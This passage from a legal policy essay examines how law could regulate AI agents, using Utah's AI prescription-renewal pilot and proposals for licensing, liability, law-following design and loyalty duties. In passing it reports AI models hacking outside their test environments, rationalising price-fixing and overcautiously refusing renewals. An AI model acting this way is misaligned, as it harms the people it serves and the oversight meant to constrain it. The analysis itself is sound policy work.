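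Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that the reason for requiring intent doesn't apply to AI systems. In US law, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. Otherwise, fear of being sued would discourage people from saying true and useful things. An AI system has no freedom of speech to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear, so the victim should not have to meet this higher test. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, the court should ask whether its developer took reasonable steps to prevent such errors. A person who deliberately uses a chatbot to defame someone would still be liable.

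A 2023 US Senate bill would have applied a similar rule to securities law. It would have removed the need to prove a guilty state of mind when AI was involved, but excused anyone who had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, prefer to keep intent requirements and let courts use a list of factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular rule. Like Ayres and Balkin, they would do this without making the system a legal person. Their approach preserves distinctions such as those between Anthropic's three models. But Anthropic needed weeks of reruns to draw those distinctions and is still unsure of some of them, and few plaintiffs would have the resources to do the same.

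### The difference between a crime and an accident

One objection is that intent separates crimes from accidents. Someone who breaks into a hospital's computers to steal records deserves prison, but a laboratory that fails to check a network setting usually doesn't. If both were guilty of hacking, the public could no longer tell from a conviction which of them had chosen to do harm.

Ayres and Balkin don't fully answer this. They argue that an AI system has no liberty for an intent requirement to protect, but they also insist that the humans behind it should be responsible, and those humans do have liberty, since a researcher can go to prison. The first remedy would be especially harsh in a criminal court, which could presume that Mythos 5 intended the break-in, attribute that intention to Anthropic, and convict the company of a deliberate act that nobody there had chosen. Their detailed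 examples, defamation and copyright, are mainly civil, and the proposal is much more convincing there. Ordering compensation doesn't make anyone a criminal, and Hugging Face's losses are the same whether or not anyone at OpenAI meant to cause them.

Lawmakers could still require intent for the crime of hacking, and add a lesser offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their AI systems from breaking into other people's computers. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 has a similar offence, which a company commits if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business for it, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. The penalty is a fine, and the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the directors knew about the bribe.

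Under such a rule, the first break-ins would be borderline cases. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, which suggests that the precaution was available. A company could respond that it had relied on a specialist partner and had never seen a model do this, but that defence would no longer work. In simulations of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer Claude models still took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, so a developer that now tests such a model without checking the connection knows what may happen.

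## How could an AI system's conduct be regulated directly?

Lawmakers could do it in at least five ways. None of them punishes the software, which has nothing to lose. Each puts pressure on a company or another human operator, but for different reasons:

| Proposal | Who is regulated | What triggers a sanction | The sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One responsible company | The company named for each agent | An act that would be illegal for a person | An order to fix the agent, a fine or a suspension |
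| An occupational licence | The system, through the company that holds its licence | Work below the profession's standard | Limits on the licence, or its loss |
| Strict liability with insurance | Whoever runs the agent | Harm, even without carelessness | Compensation, then higher premiums |
| Law-following design | Mainly the developer | Supplying an agent that does not reliably refuse illegal acts | A ban on selling or using it |
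| A duty of loyalty | The developer and the firm that offers the agent | Putting someone else's interests before the user's | Compensation or repayment of the profit |

### One responsible company

Britain's law on self-driving vehicles makes a named company responsible for how each vehicle drives. A similar law for AI agents would create a public register listing the company responsible for each agent. The regulator could then order that company to correct a misleading sales agent, and one correction would cover every shop that uses it.

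There is little evidence on how well this works, because the core of the British law isn't yet in force. California's restrictions on Waymo suggest that a regulator can act within days when it knows which company to address. But driving is an easy case, because there is a single traffic code and bystanders can see violations. An office agent might break tax law and employment law on the same day, and different authorities enforce the two.

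The British model would also not cover offences that require intent, so it would not apply if a garage's agent invented a van's service history. A general version would need objective rules, such as a ban on false statements about goods regardless of what anyone believed.

A bigger difficulty is that several companies often share control of an agent, so naming any one of them makes it answer for the others' decisions. The law can reduce this problem by letting the named company recover money from the others or, as Britain does, by excusing it from a fine when another business wholly caused the problem. The company that sells the finished agent seems the best choice, because it picks the model and can limit what customers may let the agent do. If someone downloads a free model and builds an agent at home, no company sells the finished agent, so the law would have to name that person or not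 cover the agent.

### Medical devices and medical practice

Licensing goes further, because it treats the system as a member of a profession. This approach is furthest along in medicine. US law divides medicine much as it divides driving. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices, including some software, while the states license and discipline doctors. The maker of a scanner that gives false readings answers to the FDA, while a doctor who misreads an accurate scan answers to the state.

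An AI system that prescribes drugs is both a product and an operator. In 2016 Congress exempted from device regulation some software that advises doctors, if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. That exemption doesn't fit a system that deals with patients and issues the prescription itself. Federal law also requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" before a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug, and states can't waive that requirement.

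Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions in Utah, regards its AI as part of medical practice, which the states regulate. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA said it had not authorised any AI chatbots, and it has indicated that it will take a hands-off approach, which for now leaves most of the regulation to the states.

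### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can set aside state rules for a company for a limited time, if the agency in charge of those rules agrees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, lets Doctronic's system renew prescriptions for Utah residents. The service opened in January 2026. A renewal works as follows:

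1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the system reads the drug and the dose.
3. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription.
4. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug is still working.
5. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the patient to a doctor.

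The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, reports that the original list had 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. The state has since removed two of them, including flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat.

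The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the pilot's three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews each one soon afterwards. In the third, physicians check only a random sample.

At first, Doctronic could move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. The Utah office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of drugs now needs its own 250, and that the office still has to approve the move. This is a clear improvement, since 250 renewals of blood-pressure tablets provide little evidence of how the system handles blood thinners. But 250 is still a small number for finding rare mistakes. If physicians saw no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, by a statistical rule of thumb that divides three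 by the number of cases.

### The first five months

The results so far come from Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

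For every 1,000 requests, that means the system recommended renewal in 720, and neither physician supported about 22 of those recommendations. The system declined to renew the other 280 by itself. Physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those cases, or about 87.

These figures are encouraging, but they measure how often the system and doctors agreed, not what happened to patients. The doctors also work for the company and saw only the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a question it had failed to ask. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would reduce the 87 unnecessary refusals but could increase the 22 doubtful approvals, which matter more.

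The state's own evidence is also limited. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical board, added that physicians agreed with the system about as often as with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun.

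Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah should have asked for data on renewals before the launch. The company's main study at that point tested diagnosis, which is a different task. Its diagnoses matched those of doctors in about 80% of 500 urgent-care consultations. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* notes that the JAMA Health Forum analysis made a similar criticism and found the question of accountability unresolved.

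### Who can discipline the system?

Utah's medical board can't regulate an AI system's conduct directly. Its head, the family physician Alan Smith, learned of the pilot from the news. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend it. Smith is concerned that patients' health changes between renewals. The pilot covers blood thinners, for example, which become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer. The state refused the next day because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and pointed out that the board has only an advisory role.

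Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, backed the board's call for a suspension, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. The state has since set up a working group with the board, but the AI office still makes the decision and can change or end the pilot at any time.

Suppose the system renews a blood thinner for a patient with an ulcer, who then bleeds. In the signed agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to act against a physician who is merely the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. It also promises not to act against Doctronic for the renewals themselves, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. According to the office's FAQ, however, the licensing standards for physicians are "untouched", and "there is an accountable practitioner behind every order" because a licensed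 physician's name is on every prescription.

A physician who reviews a renewal does more than lend a name, so that promise probably doesn't cover them. But later phases require fewer reviews, so more physicians will qualify for protection from professional discipline as the AI does more of the work alone.

The patient can still sue, because the agreement preserves every legal remedy. According to the FAQ, companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside their own money for claims. If Doctronic breaks the agreement and can't fix the problem, it loses its protection and faces the ordinary penalties for unlicensed practice. Losing the contract is a serious threat to the company, but nobody holds a hearing on whether the system practised medicine badly.

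Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and it is unclear whether the office has extended it. Utah has moved on to harder tasks. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports three more pilots, including one for first acne prescriptions. In that pilot, an app from the start-up Nolla Health scans the patient's face and chooses from eight treatments. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) reports that doctors review the first 100 prescriptions in advance, the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. The drugs are creams and similar treatments, so a mistake should usually cause irritated skin.

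### From a pilot to a real licence

Utah's office insists that it doesn't license AI companies to practise medicine, but one of the long-term models it is studying would come close. That model is based on a doctor's career. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would discipline the system afterwards. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many of them based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI.

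The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), a federal bill from Representative David Schweikert, would remove the federal obstacle. It would let an AI system count as a practitioner licensed by law to prescribe a drug if a state statute authorises the system to prescribe that drug and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the system as a device. The FDA requirement would add the federal review that Utah's pilot lacks. The pilot might not meet the state requirement, since it rests on a temporary agreement rather than a statute that authorises AI to prescribe.

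The bill would make AI prescribers possible without creating a way to discipline them. A state could repeal its statute and the FDA could withdraw its approval, but both are slower than a medical board's suspension of a dangerous doctor. The bill does not seem to have left committee and, like the vehicle bills, will expire with the current Congress.

Regulators should license a particular version of an AI system for particular tasks and require new tests after a significant change. Licensing suits doctors partly because the person who passes the exam is the one who goes on to practice, but a company can replace its model overnight. A fault in the new model would reach every patient, whereas a bad doctor harms only their own. Discipline would also be more effective than it is for doctors, because one suspension would stop every copy. The new tests would slow down improvements, including ones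 that make the system safer, so regulators would need a quick way to approve urgent fixes.

### Strict liability with compulsory insurance

Under this proposal, whoever runs an agent would be strictly liable for the harm it causes. The patient with the ulcer would have to prove that the renewal caused the bleeding, but would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. Insurance would provide the money for compensation.

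In October 2020, the European Parliament asked for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other losses, and require them to carry liability insurance. Its draft covered both the "front-end" operator, who benefits from the system and has some control over it, and the "back-end" operator, who keeps it running and supplies essential support. A hospital and its AI vendor could therefore both have been liable. The European Commission instead proposed the weaker AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew.

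The best evidence comes from Germany, where vehicle keepers' strict liability and insurance already protect victims when a car has no driver. Utah's insurance requirement applies part of this approach to AI, but the patient must still prove malpractice or another legal wrong.

Motor insurance works because most crashes are independent of each other, but losses caused by AI agents may not be. Suppose 10,000 shops each pay $500 a year to insure the same agent. In a normal year, 1% of the shops have a claim of $20,000, so the insurer collects $5 million and pays out $2 million. Then a bad update causes the same loss in 10% of the shops on one day, and the insurer owes $20 million. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies. A law requiring insurance for AI agents would in effect ban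 them if no insurer would sell it.

A cap on liability, as in the Parliament's draft, would make the risk easier to insure, though badly injured victims might not receive full compensation. The insurer should be able to recover what it pays out from the vendor that sent out the update. The vendor would then need its own insurance, and its premium would depend on how well it tests its updates. Starting with risky uses such as prescribing would give insurers time to collect data before the rule applied to every shop.

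Even then, insurance is a weak way to stop misconduct that hurts nobody in particular. A robotaxi that runs a red light on an empty street causes no loss, so strict liability has no effect on it.

### Agents that obey the law

The proposals so far apply pressure after an agent misbehaves or require a company to pass tests beforehand. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build agents that refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to. These agents would still serve their users loyally within the law.

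The paper's main concern is governments' use of AI agents. A human official can refuse an illegal order, and an official who obeys one may face prison. That check disappears if the official's work is done by an agent that obeys illegal orders, which the paper calls an "AI henchman". Lawsuits are a poor remedy because officials and governments often have legal immunity, so the paper favours requirements that apply before a government may use an agent.

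O'Keefe and colleagues would also impose legal duties on the agents themselves, without making them full legal persons. These duties could let courts hold a company vicariously liable when its agent breaks them, even though the agent itself can't pay a fine. For example, if an agent had a legal duty not to steal data, a court could find that it broke the duty and make the company behind it pay.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, treats direct regulation of an AI system's conduct as part of a wider research field with three branches. In the first, researchers design systems to comply with the content of legal rules. In the second, they borrow methods that judges use to interpret unclear texts, which could help an AI agent interpret an unclear instruction. In the third, they use legal ideas, such as the duties of a human agent to a principal,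 as models for design.

An example in Kolt's earlier article shows why interpretation matters. A user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't mention fake reviews or price-fixing, but a human employee would understand that the boss had not authorised them. An agent needs either the same understanding or a rule that produces the same result.

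The proposal is more realistic now that language models can read statutes, because programmers no longer have to translate each law into code. But a model that can read a law won't necessarily obey it, and the failures so far have different causes. A legal database might have prevented the shopkeeping agents' onion contract, but not the price-fixing that Claude Fable 5 rationalised. A ban on hacking wouldn't have stopped Claude Mythos 5 unless it also required the model to treat a system as real when unsure.

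Much of the law is also unclear, so a cautious agent might refuse to do things that are legal. A company that trains agents would in effect decide what the law means for millions of users. In a dictatorship, a law-abiding agent might refuse to help someone criticise the government. O'Keefe and colleagues reduce these problems by concentrating on high-stakes uses and on central parts of constitutional and criminal law. For ordinary business, an agent could refuse clear violations and ask a human about unclear cases. A legislature could also require agents to refuse to break the law without requiring them to report users to the police.

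A regulator would still need a way to test the agents. Asking them about the law would reveal the onion mistake but not the price-fixing, since the model gave the right answer when asked about it. The tests would have to give agents a goal, a reason to cheat and enough time to do so.

### A duty of loyalty

An AI agent can obey every law and still serve someone other than the person it is supposed to serve. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) distinguishes two duties that lawyers, doctors and financial advisers owe their clients. The duty of care requires them to do the work well, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the client first. A doctor breaches the duty of care by making an avoidable mistake, and the duty of loyalty by prescribing a drug because its maker pays for the doctor's holidays.

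Product liability covers only part of an AI system's conduct. An investment agent that steers customers into funds with high fees is disloyal to them, but it may work exactly as its maker intended and injure nobody. The firm that offers the agent may owe the customer a duty of loyalty, but the developer usually doesn't, even though it may have chosen the agent's goals.

Human supervision doesn't solve the problem either. ZwillGen, a law firm, imagines one adviser supervising 10,000 AI-managed accounts. Spending one minute on each would take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, and the AI could trade again before the adviser finished.

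Doctronic's service offers a smaller example. The company normally charges $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors. If it also charged for visits that its own system ordered, it would earn more from a system that was too cautious. Nothing suggests that Doctronic set up its system this way, and the high rate of unnecessary referrals could simply reflect the caution expected of a new medical product. But in its FAQ, Utah promises only that companies gain nothing from referring fewer patients to a human. A duty of loyalty would also cover the incentive to refer too many.

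ZwillGen suggests two ways to create the duty. The first would extend fiduciary law, the law of trusted relationships, to developers that market agents as substitutes for professionals. A precedent is ERISA, the US law on employee benefit plans, which makes a company a fiduciary to the extent that it has discretion over a plan's money, even if it never meets the workers whose pensions are at stake. The second would widen the meaning of "defect" to include a design that foreseeably favours someone else over the user. This would fit into existing lawsuits more easily, but ZwillGen warns that it could reduce a relationship of trust to a compliance checklist.

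Neither has been tried on AI agents, and loyalty is hard to prove. An adviser who recommends an expensive fund may honestly believe in it, and the customer sees only one recommendation. A regulator can test software in a way it can't test a human, by giving the agent the same customer 10,000 times, with and without a commission for the seller, and comparing the recommendations. If the expensive fund appears in 60% of the answers with the commission and 20% without it, the regulator can show that the commission changed the advice without knowing what the agent was thinking.

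The duty also needs limits. A shop's sales agent works for the shop, as a human salesperson does, and should be honest with customers without having to send them to a cheaper competitor. The duty makes most sense when an agent acts on the user's behalf or replaces a professional who would owe it. Many agents will serve both sides at once, for example by advising a customer while selling the product, and the law would have to require them to at least disclose the conflict of interest.

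### Identifying the agent

All five proposals fail if nobody can tell whose agent did something. The victim of a false email from an unknown agent can't complain to the responsible company, check a licence or find an insurer. Number plates solve this problem for cars by letting the police trace a vehicle without showing the owner's name to everyone on the road.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving agents identifiers, monitoring them in real time and keeping records of their activity. An agent could attach its identifier to each email, order or website request, and an authority could use it to find the company behind the agent and the version that was running.

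Companies won't always want to identify their agents, as Perplexity's dispute with Amazon showed. A law could require them to, but shops might then block every agent that helps customers find lower prices elsewhere. Lawmakers would need to decide when a business may refuse an identified agent. Criminals would ignore the identification requirement, but payment companies and websites could refuse high-risk requests from agents without an identifier.

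### Logs that show who controlled what

An identifier leads to a company, but several companies may have contributed to a single act. Suppose that a renewal system runs on another developer's model and renews a blood thinner for the patient with the ulcer. The log would need to record each step and who controlled it:

| What the log shows | Who probably has to answer |
|---|---|
| The system never asked about bleeding | The renewal company |
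| It asked, and the patient gave a false answer | The patient, unless other records showed the ulcer |
| The pharmacy database supplied an outdated prescription | The database company, and the renewal company if it missed a conflict |
| The system flagged the ulcer, but a physician approved the renewal | The physician |
| A new version of the model started skipping the question | The model's developer, and the renewal company if it did not test the update |

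The log therefore needs to include the model's version and the information the system received, as well as the instructions, actions and approvals that Yao's standard covers and the handovers that Srinivasan would record.

A patient who wants to sue needs the record of their own conversation, and a monthly average can't replace it. Utah's agreement with Doctronic shows how easily lawmakers can overlook this. Doctronic has to send the state monthly reports and a random sample of cases, but the agreement excused its system from a telehealth rule that requires providers to create medical records and make them available to patients. The state later announced better requirements for electronic health records, which should help.

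Full logs would also contain medical histories, private messages and bank details. The company could encrypt the logs and release the relevant part to a regulator, a court or the person concerned. Sending a digital fingerprint of each entry to an outside body would make later changes easy to detect without revealing the contents.

### Are the existing regulators enough?

Britain's regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications agree that AI agents fall under their existing rules and that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce a firm's responsibility for complying with the law. They say so in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from their joint body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The paper is meant for discussion and isn't a statement of policy.

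When a firm uses the agent, the regulators have a good case. Financial firms already have a Consumer Duty to deliver good outcomes for their customers, which covers some of what a duty of loyalty would require. The data protection regulator's rules require traceable logs and meaningful human involvement. The regulators are also experimenting with agents that check whether companies comply. New legislation that ignored these measures would waste time and could give firms two conflicting sets of duties.

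The paper also identifies problems that are harder to solve with existing powers. Agents can coordinate prices without being told to, and agents that seem harmless individually can cause harm together. When many agents interact, it is hard to establish who is responsible. The DRCF suggests mapping these systems and setting clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a human. Both would help, but a regulator would still have to work out which firm broke the law before it could fine that firm.
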